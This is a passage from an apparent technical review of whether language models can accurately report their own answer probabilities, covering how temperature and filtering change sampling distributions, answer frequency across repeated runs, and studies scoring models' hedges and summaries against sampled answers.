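If the model states a difference of $r$ and the measured difference is $g$, it scores $1-(r-g)^2$. It also scores 1 if it correctly names the second most likely answer and 0 if it doesn't. The task score is the average of these two scores. Zeng and colleagues then subtract the score of a dummy predictor that answers every question with the model's average difference and its most common second choice. The result is the model's *skill*.

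They publish the effect of the task on overall skill for seven open models, and adding it to the other nine tasks lowered the average every time, by between 0.008 and 0.040. Their explanation is that the dummy predictor already scores about 0.55 to 0.68, which leaves only a small remainder for the model. The averages imply something worse. If all ten tasks count equally, as in their formula, the skill on this task is ten times the new average minus nine times the old one. For DeepSeek-V3.1 that is

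$$10 \times 0.123 - 9 \times 0.147 = -0.093.$$

The same calculation gives a negative figure for all seven models, from about −0.02 for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.3-70B to −0.33 for GPT-OSS-20B. On average, the models' reports of their own option probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess would have been.

That is a poor result, but reports with negative skill can still carry information. Suppose the true differences on two questions are 0.9 and 0.7, and a model reports 0.5 and 0.3. It has ranked the questions correctly and stated the gap between them exactly, yet it scores 0.84 on each, while a constant guess of 0.8 scores 0.99. The scoring also gives the worst possible mark to replies that a program can't parse, so some of the loss may come from formatting. To distinguish a biased report from an uninformed one, a researcher would have to check whether the stated differences rise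 and fall with the measured ones across questions.

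## The distribution after temperature, top-k and top-p

A service samples answers from the raw distribution only when it runs at temperature 1 with no filter or other adjustment. Otherwise it first turns the raw distribution into a decoding distribution, and a self-report that matches one often won't match the other.

### How the numbers change

Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ before softmax has the same effect as raising each raw probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. This is because $e^{z_i/T}$ equals $(e^{z_i})^{1/T}$, and $p(i)$ is just $e^{z_i}$ divided by a constant. So

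$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2. The squares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365, so the probability of A becomes 0.25/0.365, or 0.685.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that samples at $T = 0.5$ by drawing two answers from the raw distribution, keeping the answer if they agree, and starting again if they don't. The two draws agree with probability 0.365 and are both A with probability 0.25, so the share of A among the kept answers is again 0.685.

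Filtering sets some probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes for top-k. If $q$ is the distribution that enters the filter and $S$ is the set of tokens it keeps, the result is

$$q_S(i) = \frac{q(i)}{\sum_{j \in S} q(j)} \text{ for } i \text{ in } S, \qquad q_S(i) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Together the two formulas give the following values for the running example.

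| Settings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| T = 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| T = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| T = 0.5, then top-p of 0.9 | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9, then T = 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.248 | 0.062 | 0 |

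The last two rows apply the same settings in a different order. At $T = 0.5$, A and B together have a probability of 0.932, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.9, so top-p removes C. In the raw distribution they total only 0.80, so C stays. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes which tokens rank highest. vLLM applies temperature before the filters. A researcher who assumed the opposite order would calculate 0.690 for A, when vLLM uses 0.735.

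The row for $T = 0$ is a convention, since the formula would divide by zero. vLLM picks the highest-scoring token whenever the temperature is below 0.00001. A real service may still give different answers at temperature 0. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count repeated letters and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0. The five runs agreed, meaning all were right or all were wrong, at 83 percent of the lengths included in all five runs. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed at 87 percent.

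The table in the example treats each letter as one token, but temperature acts on tokens, not answers. If the 0.50 for A were split equally between "A" and " A" with a leading space, the two spellings together would get only 0.52 at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$ the program would pick B, because its 0.30 is more than the 0.25 for each spelling of A.

The values for $T = 2$ also assume that the program can output only the four letters. Suppose the letters share 0.999 of the raw probability, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At $T = 2$ those other tokens would together get 84 percent, and A would get 6 percent instead of 38. Real models spread the remaining probability less evenly, but Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, observed a similar effect. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to 500 creative prompts and recorded the highest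 logits at every step. At $T = 1.5$, 88 percent of the tokens drawn were outside the top 200, while at $T = 0.8$ only 0.09 percent were outside the top 100.

### Which probabilities the software returns

Researchers usually get a model's probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities. The older version of vLLM returned log-probabilities computed after penalties and temperature, while the current version returns raw values by default. According to vLLM's user guide, researchers can switch from the default mode, `raw_logprobs`, to `processed_logprobs` to get the values after all adjustments, including temperature and filtering. Two other modes return the logits before and after the adjustments.

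For the running example at $T = 0.5$ and top-p 0.9, the log-probabilities at each stage are as follows, with probabilities in brackets.

| Answer | Raw | After temperature | After temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.693 (0.500) | −0.378 (0.685) | −0.307 (0.735) |
| C | −1.897 (0.150) | −2.786 (0.062) | −∞ (0) |

According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, that version began computing "processed" values after top-k and top-p as well, instead of at an earlier stage. An upgrade could therefore change A's value from −0.378 to −0.307 with the same model, prompt and settings.

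At temperature 0, the processed values differ from the decoding distribution. When every request in a batch is greedy, vLLM picks the top token and calculates the processed values without applying temperature or filters. In the running example, it would return the logarithm of 0.50 for A, although it picks A every time. A researcher who scored reports against that value would mark a correct report of "100%" as wrong by 50 percentage points.

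Recording the full raw distribution together with the settings is safer, because a reader can use them to calculate the decoding distribution but can't recover C's raw probability once top-p has set it to zero.

### Why an unaided report can't follow the settings

Two services could run the same network on the same prompt, one at $T = 0.5$ and the other at $T = 2$, with no mention of temperature in the prompt. Until the first token is drawn, the network is in the same state in both services, because temperature isn't one of its inputs. Yet the correct report of the chance of A is 68.5 percent at $T = 0.5$ and 37.9 percent at $T = 2$. If both services give the same report, at least one is off by more than 15 percentage points.

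The two services might still produce different reports, because each samples the words of its report at its own temperature, but the difference need not match the change in the correct figure. If the network gives the reply "50%" a probability of 0.6 and the reply "70%" a probability of 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of "50%" to 0.69, even though the correct figure moves close to 70 percent.

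The argument applies to reports that state a probability, but it doesn't necessarily apply when a model only names its likely answer. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.50 to both A and "I would answer A", and the probabilities for the other letters match in the same way. A change in temperature would then affect predictions and answers equally, so over many runs the share of predictions that name A would match the share of answers that are A. But a researcher would have to count those predictions to get a probability, because no single prediction contains one.

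Some experimental systems choose their own settings, so the argument doesn't apply to them in this form. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, added two small networks to existing language models. At each step, these networks take the top layer's output, from which the model computes its logits, and produce a temperature and a top-p value for the next token. Two copies with the same prompt would therefore use the same settings. The model may still be unable to report them, because later steps can't access the top layer's output and Wang and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes other methods that choose the temperature from the context.

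In an ordinary service, a model can report the decoding distribution reliably only if it gets information about the settings some other way. That information could come from the prompt, from text the program has already sampled, or from training.

### When the prompt states the settings

An operator can write in the prompt that the service runs at temperature 0.5 with no top-k or top-p filter. To report the sampling distribution accurately, the model then has to start from its raw distribution and calculate how the temperature changes it.

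A model that can detect only A's raw probability cannot work out A's probability after rescaling, which also depends on the probabilities of all the other answers. If A and B each have 0.50, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 leaves A at 0.50. If A has 0.50 and fifty other answers have 0.01 each, the same change raises A to 0.98.

When the sampling settings are stated, a correct report is better evidence about self-knowledge than an incorrect one. A model that answers many varied questions correctly probably has information about its raw distribution, though an outsider might also have guessed the answers. A model that answers incorrectly may lack that information or may have miscalculated. To tell which, a researcher could test the arithmetic alone by giving the model the four raw probabilities and the temperature and asking for the result.

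The prompt might also misstate the settings. Wang and colleagues trained their system to adjust its temperature in response to instructions. Across 100 questions, a request for low diversity lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61. But a request for no randomness lowered the temperature only modestly, leaving it well above zero. If a model took that request as a description of its settings, it would report near-certainty about answers that still varied.

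### When earlier text gives the settings away

A high temperature produces more unlikely tokens, so the drawn text contains evidence about the setting. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates the temperature by finding the value at which the expected total of the logits equals the total for the drawn tokens. In the running example, the expected logit of a drawn letter is 2.08 at $T = 0.5$, 1.85 at $T = 1$ and 1.63 at $T = 2$. If the logits of many drawn letters averaged 2.08, the estimate would be 0.5. A single letter provides very little evidence, because the possible logits are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 at every temperature.

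Mikhaylovskiy tested how well small and medium-sized open models could estimate the temperature used to generate their own text, with ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures. For most models, the estimates were close to the true setting except at the extremes. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the text can't be used to tell them apart. Models from the same family could also estimate each other's temperatures reasonably well, so this evidence is available to outsiders.

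The method needs exact logits, which a model can't read back from its earlier steps, so it would have to judge by the text. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then decide whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded "HIGH". When they asked it only to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They chose these examples to illustrate a concept of introspection and didn't measure how often the model was right.

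Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested this further in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, and to judge whether their own temperature was high or low. They used 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with three runs for each prompt. Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature.

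All four models then judged the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, and their accuracy was no better than chance. Models that had just written a sentence did no better than other models that read it along with a description of the prompt.

One sentence may be too little text, since Mikhaylovskiy's estimates used 200 tokens. A model might do better after a long conversation. But a verdict of "LOW" would still be too vague to determine the decoding distribution. In the running example, A has a probability of 0.83 at $T = 0.3$ and 0.55 at $T = 0.8$, and both temperatures are below the usual default of 1.

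Success by this route would also not show privileged access, because outsiders could use the same text, as Zakharova points out in *Missing the Subject*. The text would still help the model give a more accurate report, provided the model could also use its raw distribution.

### When the settings never change

A setting that never changes doesn't have to appear in the prompt, because a model can learn it in training. If a company always trained and ran a model at $T = 0.5$, and trained it to predict its own answers, the model could learn to report 0.685 in cases where the network computes 0.50. It wouldn't need to represent the temperature as a number or do the arithmetic explicitly.

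Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 offered no control over temperature: 27 OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, five Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onwards, and one Google model. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, only the default temperature of 1 is supported. If the service also applies no filter or other adjustment, the decoding distribution is the same as the raw one, and an accurate report can't show which of the two the model has learned.

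Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offers a better test in principle. According to Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference*, users can't change its temperature, and its top-p is always 0.95. If its temperature is 1, top-p filtering would remove D from the running example, because the probabilities of A, B and C add up to 0.95. The correct report for D would be 5 percent under the raw distribution and zero under the decoding distribution.

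In practice, it would be hard to tell the difference. A top-p of 0.95 multiplies the probabilities it keeps by at most 1/0.95, so A's probability would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.53. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worse than a constant guess, so their errors could easily hide a gap this small. A report of zero for D might also be 5 percent rounded down.

Researchers could run a clearer experiment on an open model by training it to predict its own answers at $T = 0.5$ and then running it at $T = 2$ without mentioning the change. If the model had learned the old setting as a constant, it would keep reporting about 69 percent for A, although the correct figure had fallen to 38 percent. The same error could occur in a commercial service if the company changed the sampling settings after training.

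### Should the decoding distribution be the reference?

The argument for scoring against the decoding distribution is that it determines what users see. If the service draws option A with probability 0.735, a company that wants to know how often its assistant will recommend A needs that figure, not the network's 0.50. For a one-token answer, the decoding distribution gives the long-run share of answers that will be A. Longer answers are more complicated because the program applies the temperature at every token.

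The objection to scoring against this distribution is that it depends on a program outside the model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) states that temperature changes how the program explores a distribution, not what the model knows. Parupudi and colleagues call the raw distribution the model's "untouched belief". That label is misleading, but the objection doesn't depend on it. An operator can make an accurate report inaccurate by changing the temperature, without changing anything in the network.

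One reply is that users deal with the network and the program as a single system, so a report about "your answers" should describe what that system produces. This is a reasonable account of what users want to know, but it doesn't give the network the decoding settings, so a low score for an unaided report may show only that the settings were missing. The objection is much weaker when the prompt states the settings correctly, because the model then has the information needed to work out the decoding distribution from the raw one.

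Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by stating the sampling settings in the question. "How likely are you to answer A at temperature 1 with no filter?" refers to the raw distribution, and the same question with temperature 0.5 refers to a decoding distribution. Researchers could also ask both about the same quiz question to test whether the model adjusts its report in the right direction when the stated temperature changes.

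## How often a whole answer appears across repeated runs

*Answer frequency* is the probability that a complete run, started afresh from the same context, ends in a given answer, whatever tokens come before it. The raw and decoding distributions each cover only the next token, so neither gives a probability for an answer longer than one token. If a model writes a page of reasoning and then answers "Paris", the program has drawn hundreds of tokens, each from a different distribution.

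### Adding up the outputs

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define this probability with a *parser*, a rule that takes a complete output and returns the answer it gives. If $y$ is an output and $\varphi(y)$ is the answer that the parser finds in it, the frequency of answer $a$ is

$$g(a) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=a} P(y).$$

Here $P(y)$ is the product of the probabilities with which the program drew each token of the output, so it depends on temperature and filtering. The earlier total of 0.865 for Paris, summed over three ways of giving that answer, was a frequency of this kind at temperature 1 with no filtering.

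Some outputs give no answer because the model refuses or reaches the length limit. Arabi and colleagues' parser returns a special symbol for these outputs, and Wagner and Abend add a similar category, so failed runs stay in the total. Suppose a model answers A in 45 percent of runs, answers B in 45 percent, and gives no usable answer in the other 10 percent. A researcher who discarded the failed runs would calculate 50 percent for A and mark a correct report of 45 percent as wrong.

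For long outputs there are far too many strings to add up, so researchers run the model repeatedly and count.

### Which outputs count as the same answer

Suppose someone asks a model 20 times when Barack Obama was born. It replies "1961" six times, "In 1961" four times, "August 4, 1961" six times and "March 9, 1961" four times. How often each answer appears depends on which replies are counted as the same answer.

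| Answer | Identical text | Same meaning | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| "In 1961" | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| "August 4, 1961" | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| "March 9, 1961" | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Matching identical text works well when answers are letters or numbers. For most math problems, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses pattern matching to extract the final answer and then standardizes its format. For other questions, it uses a second language model to extract short answers and group them.

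In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. "1961" and "In 1961" therefore count as the same answer. "August 4, 1961" implies "1961", but "1961" doesn't imply the full date, so those two count separately.

In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues consider this rule too strict, because models often add unnecessary detail. A model that says "Hawaii" in some runs and "Honolulu, Hawaii" in others isn't hesitating between two birthplaces. They therefore count only contradictions against an answer:

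$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = \frac{k - c(A)}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of further runs and $c(A)$ is the number of those runs whose answer contradicts $A$. A language model judges each pair. On 100 examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

The results of this rule don't form a distribution. In the table, "August 4, 1961" gets 80 percent and "March 9, 1961" gets 70 percent, although no single run gives both dates. This happens because the ten vaguer replies count towards each. A model that reports probabilities summing to 1 can't match that column. The rule also treats refusals as agreement, since the judge's instructions class an evasive reply as "no contradiction". If a model said "1961" in five runs and declined to answer in 15, the answer would score 100 percent, whereas a parser with a category for invalid outputs would give it 25 percent.

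Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools on 1,000 pairs of answers for each type of error. They deliberately chose difficult pairs. Classifiers that check whether one text implies another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Tools that compare the general content of two texts made the opposite mistake, averaging 0.91 for answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Kuhn and colleagues had found their own classifier right on 92.7 and 95.5 percent of hand-labeled cases from two datasets. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares three automatic methods with a person's grouping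 and reports agreement scores from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

A classifier that counts two wordings of the same answer as different answers can make an accurate self-report look wrong. If a model always answers Paris but uses a short form half the time and a long form the other half, the classifier would put the frequency of each at 50 percent. A correct report of 100 percent would then look badly overconfident.

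Much of the ambiguity disappears if the question to the model states which replies count. All 20 replies about Obama count for "How likely are you to give a date in 1961?", but only ten count for "How likely are you to give only the year 1961?"

### When the model reasons first

Suppose a model can approach a problem through either of two lines of reasoning. It takes the first with probability 0.6, and that line makes answer A 99 percent likely. It takes the second with probability 0.4, and that line makes answer B 99 percent likely. If the remaining 1 percent goes to the other answer in each case, the frequency of A is

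$$g(A) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598.$$

In a run that follows the first line of reasoning, the network gives A a probability of 0.99 at the final token, but only about 60 percent of all runs end in A. The 0.99 is the probability of A given the reasoning already written. If the model reported 60 percent before it started reasoning, it would be almost exactly right about how often runs end in A, but 39 percentage points below the final-token probability in this run.

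Averaging the final-token probabilities over many runs gives an answer's frequency only if the researcher uses the probability of that same answer in every run. The average probability of A is 0.598, but the average probability of whichever answer the model gave is about 0.98, because the reasoning in each run makes the answer it leads to nearly certain.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models a test covering 57 subjects and measured the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. They asked first for an immediate answer and then for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. With reasoning, many of the probabilities were close to 1. These probabilities measure how strongly the written reasoning favors the chosen option, but not how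 often the model would choose it in a new run.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the point where a response's outcome becomes settled. They took a response from GPT-3.5, replaced individual tokens with likely alternatives, and had the model finish the text many times from each point. In one response to a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most common outcome through the early tokens. After a single token in the reasoning, the outcomes shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The probabilities at the final tokens would have indicated near-certainty about Mia Sara and would not have reflected the earlier alternatives.

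When a model reasons before answering, the correct answer can also appear in only a modest share of runs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that when base models reason through grade-school math problems, the most common answer is almost always right, but many runs end in something else.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole outputs

Applying the temperature formula directly to answer frequencies can give the wrong result. Suppose a model's first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. X leads to two equally likely endings, Y leads to only one, and each ending gives a different answer.

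| Output | T = 1 | T = 0.5, applied to each token | T = 0.5, applied to whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first ending | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| X, second ending | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| Y | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |

When the program applies the temperature to each token, the probabilities for the first token become 0.692 for X and 0.308 for Y. The two endings after X remain equally likely, so each of those outputs gets 0.346. Applying the temperature to whole outputs means squaring their probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and dividing each square by the total of the squares, 0.34. This raises the probability of the output that starts with Y from 0.4 to 0.471, whereas applying the temperature to each token lowers it to 0.308.

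Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that applying temperature to each token is equivalent to applying it to whole outputs. The per-token procedure adds the probabilities of everything that can follow X and then squares the total, which gives $(0.3+0.3)^2 = 0.36$. The whole-output procedure squares each probability before adding, which gives $0.3^2+0.3^2 = 0.18$. Y has only one continuation, so it gets 0.16 either way. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which happens at every token in the first procedure and only once, over complete outputs, in the second.

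Ordinary services apply temperature to each token. Applying it exactly to whole outputs would require a sum over every possible output, so researchers approximate it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing methods are inaccurate with realistic amounts of computation. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to sample this way in a single run. The training changes the network's own probabilities, and therefore the correct self-report at any temperature.

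Lowering the temperature never changes which single token is most likely, but it can change which whole answer is most likely. In the example, Y is the most common answer at $T = 1$ and the least common at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$ it never appears, because the program always starts with X. The self-report "I would most often answer Y" is therefore true at $T = 1$ but false at the two lower temperatures.

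Telling the model the temperature may not be enough either. Suppose the model can correctly report that it gives answer Y in 40 percent of runs at $T = 1$, and it is told that the service uses $T = 0.5$. If it applied the temperature formula to its three answer frequencies, it would report 47 percent, but the correct figure is 31 percent. Calculating the correct figure requires information about how the model's possible outputs branch.

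### How many runs are enough

An estimate from a limited number of runs contains random error. If the true frequency is $p$ and the researcher counts over $n$ independent runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| True frequency | 5 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.112 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.219 | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.067 | 0.042 |

Five runs can't reliably distinguish 0.50 from 0.69 in the opening puzzle, because the standard error is larger than the gap. With 50 runs, the gap is more than two and a half standard errors.

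The random error also affects the score of a perfect self-report. If a model reports $q$ and the researcher's estimate is $\hat p$, the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(q-\hat p)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

When $q = p$, only the second term remains. For a true frequency of 0.6, a perfect report has an expected squared error of 0.048 with five runs, 0.012 with 20 and 0.0048 with 50. Being wrong by 10 percentage points adds 0.01, which is less than the noise contributes with 20 runs.

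The second term is zero if a model always gives the same answer, and largest if it gives an answer half the time. A consistent model's self-reports will therefore seem more accurate than a variable model's, even if both report their frequencies perfectly. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, which on average equals the added noise. Arabi and colleagues make a similar correction when they test whether models can sample from a given distribution, subtracting the error that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

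Rare answers need more runs. An answer with a true frequency of 5 percent has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in 20 runs and an 8 percent chance of never appearing in 50. Unanimous results can also mislead, because an answer with a true frequency of 86 percent will appear in all 20 runs about 5 percent of the time, and the standard error calculated from those runs would be zero.

Yona and colleagues (2024) used 20 further runs per question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues' *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (2025) both use 50. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough to predict which answers are correct, but that requires only a useful ranking of questions, and scoring a percentage requires an accurate frequency for each one.

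### Should answer frequency be the reference?

Anyone who can run a model can estimate its answer frequencies. This doesn't require access to logits, so it works for commercial models that don't return probabilities or let users choose the temperature. Answer frequency also gives a single number for a free-form answer of any length.

The frequency of a whole answer across repeated runs is also close to what people ordinarily mean by "How often would you say this?" Yona and colleagues (2026) propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Users can check such a statement without knowing what a token is. They have to ask again in a fresh run, though, because a model that can see its earlier answer may simply repeat it.

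The same paper argues that models could in principle report this kind of confidence accurately, because it depends only on their internal state. A model would only need to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and express that in words. This is plausible for a one-token answer at temperature 1. But answer frequency in general also depends on the decoding settings, which aren't part of the model's internal state, and on the researcher's rule for grouping answers. The researcher can state both in the question, although a model that knows the temperature may still be unable to work out its effect on a long answer.

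Reasoning is a more serious obstacle. In the example with two lines of reasoning, a model that must report before reasoning would need to anticipate both lines and how often it takes each. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that on hard problems a model usually doesn't know its final answer until it has finished reasoning. The network and the settings determine the frequency of 0.598, but the network need not compute it during a run.

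Letting the model reason before it reports doesn't solve this. It would follow one line of reasoning and might then report the probability of A given that line, which is 99 percent in 60 percent of cases and 1 percent in the rest. These reports average 59.8 percent, the correct figure, but each one is off by 39 or 59 percentage points. Always reporting 50 percent would be off by only 10. If the researcher meant to ask about runs that continue from the existing reasoning, 99 percent would be correct after a line of reasoning that favors A, so the researcher must specify where the repeated runs begin.

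A model could do better by trying the problem several times and counting its answers before it reports. Kirchhof and colleagues found that sampling answers and then summarizing them can produce faithful descriptions of a model's answer distribution. But an outsider who read the same samples could write the same summary, so the report's accuracy would not be evidence of privileged access.

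## Experiments that check self-reports against repeated runs

Experiments that compare self-reports with repeated runs ask the model for different things. Some score the hedges in an ordinary answer, some score a written summary of all the answers the model might give, and some score a percentage. A low score means something different in each case, because a model can hedge or list possible answers without describing its own output.

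### Hedged answers

In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues asked five models, ranging from Gemini Nano to GPT-4, factual questions from two datasets. Each model gave one answer under greedy decoding. The researchers then sampled 20 more answers and took the share that didn't contradict the first as the model's confidence in it. A second language model judged how *decisive* the wording was, meaning how likely a reader would think the claim was true from the wording alone. For an answer with one claim, the score is

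$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

Suppose "I think it was 1961" has a decisiveness of 0.6. If 12 of the 20 further answers are consistent with it, the original answer scores 1. If all 20 are, it scores 0.6, because the model hedged more than the consistency of its answers warranted.

A model that nearly always repeats its answers could get a high average score by never hedging. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues average the scores within ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, which they use as a baseline.

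With a plain prompt, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With an instruction to express uncertainty, most scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.63. The best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure people and things. Adding worked examples to the instruction lowered that score to 0.53. The scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer. The share of these questions rose from 1 percent with the plain prompt to 10 percent with the instruction.

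A score above 0.5 doesn't show that a model's hedges track its confidence. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, its score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

This is 0.5 for $d = 1$, but 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. A model that sounded half sure of everything would therefore beat Gemini Ultra's 0.70 without any information about its own output. The paper also gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, even in two of the best-performing combinations of model and prompt, better supports the paper's negative conclusion.

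*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of score to 16 models and ten datasets. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five simple prompts for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers then used instructions that describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging. On PopQA, these raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75.

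People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction in 83 percent of comparisons, so the method may well be useful. But a model would also score 0.75 by hedging every answer to a middling degree. When Liu and colleagues removed the descriptions of self-awareness and kept the advice on hedging, GPT-4o-Mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on telling the model to attend to its own uncertainty.

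Some of the low scores are also hard to interpret. A model whose answers cover every confidence band scores at least about 0.2, however badly it hedges. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset without special instructions, and Tulu 3 70B scored 0.13 on another, so some bands must have contained no answers in each case. When bands are empty, a model that never hedges no longer scores 0.5.

*MetaFaith* also differs from the 2024 study in how it obtains the 20 comparison answers. It uses *beam search*, which keeps the most promising partial texts at each step and extends them, instead of drawing one token at a time. Standard beam search returns texts that all differ from one another, so a likely answer needn't appear more often than an unlikely one. In the running example, four beams would return A, B, C and D once each. Counting them would give A 25 percent, although the model answers A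 in half of its runs at temperature 1. The *MetaFaith* scores therefore compare hedges with a set of likely answers, not with answer frequencies.

Yona and colleagues (2026) put the typical score of current models at 0.5 to 0.7, without reporting new measurements, and conclude that expressed uncertainty is weakly aligned with the model's own confidence. The range alone doesn't establish even a weak link, because constant hedging can produce any score within it.

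Wagner and Abend's objection applies to all these scores, because a model could reasonably hedge an answer it would give every time. Poor scores show that users can't infer a model's consistency from its hedges, but they don't show how the model would answer a question about its consistency.

### Summaries of all the answers

In *SelfReflect*, the latest version of their *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe all the answers it might give and how likely each one is, whereas a hedge concerns only one answer. They compare the description with 50 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1.

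Comparing a paragraph with 50 answers is difficult, so the researchers use a fill-in-the-blank test.

1. They sample another answer from the model and hide one word.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the summary and assigns probabilities to possible missing words.
3. The judge does the same after reading the 50 answers instead.
4. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many hidden words, answers and questions.

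In the paper's illustration, the question is who Australia's first prime minister was, and the hidden word is the surname after "Edmund". The judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the sampled answers. A lower score is better because it means the summary and the answers lead the judge to similar guesses.

The test is good at detecting omissions. In 93 percent of pairs, it scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities and details. It is less precise about percentages. On four-option questions, the researchers could also compare the percentages in a summary with the counts. The test's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with that comparison on individual questions, and the two methods ranked types of summary identically when averaged over a dataset. The researchers wrote those summaries to test the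 metric, so this part doesn't show how accurately models state their own percentages.

Kirchhof and colleagues used the model's greedy answer, without any summary, as a baseline. This baseline is hard to beat when a model always gives the same answer to a question, because that answer is then the best possible summary. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave the same answer every time on 71 percent of questions.

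The 16 models without built-in reasoning barely improved on this baseline, or did worse, when they wrote a summary directly. In thousandths, where lower is better, Qwen2.5 72B scored 91 for its greedy answer alone, 94 for a direct summary and 96 for a summary after step-by-step reasoning. Gemma 3 27B scored 100, 113 and 120, respectively. The largest improvement for any of the 16 was two thousandths. Four models trained to reason also scored worse with summaries than with their greedy answers alone. QwQ 32B, for example, went from 96 to 105.

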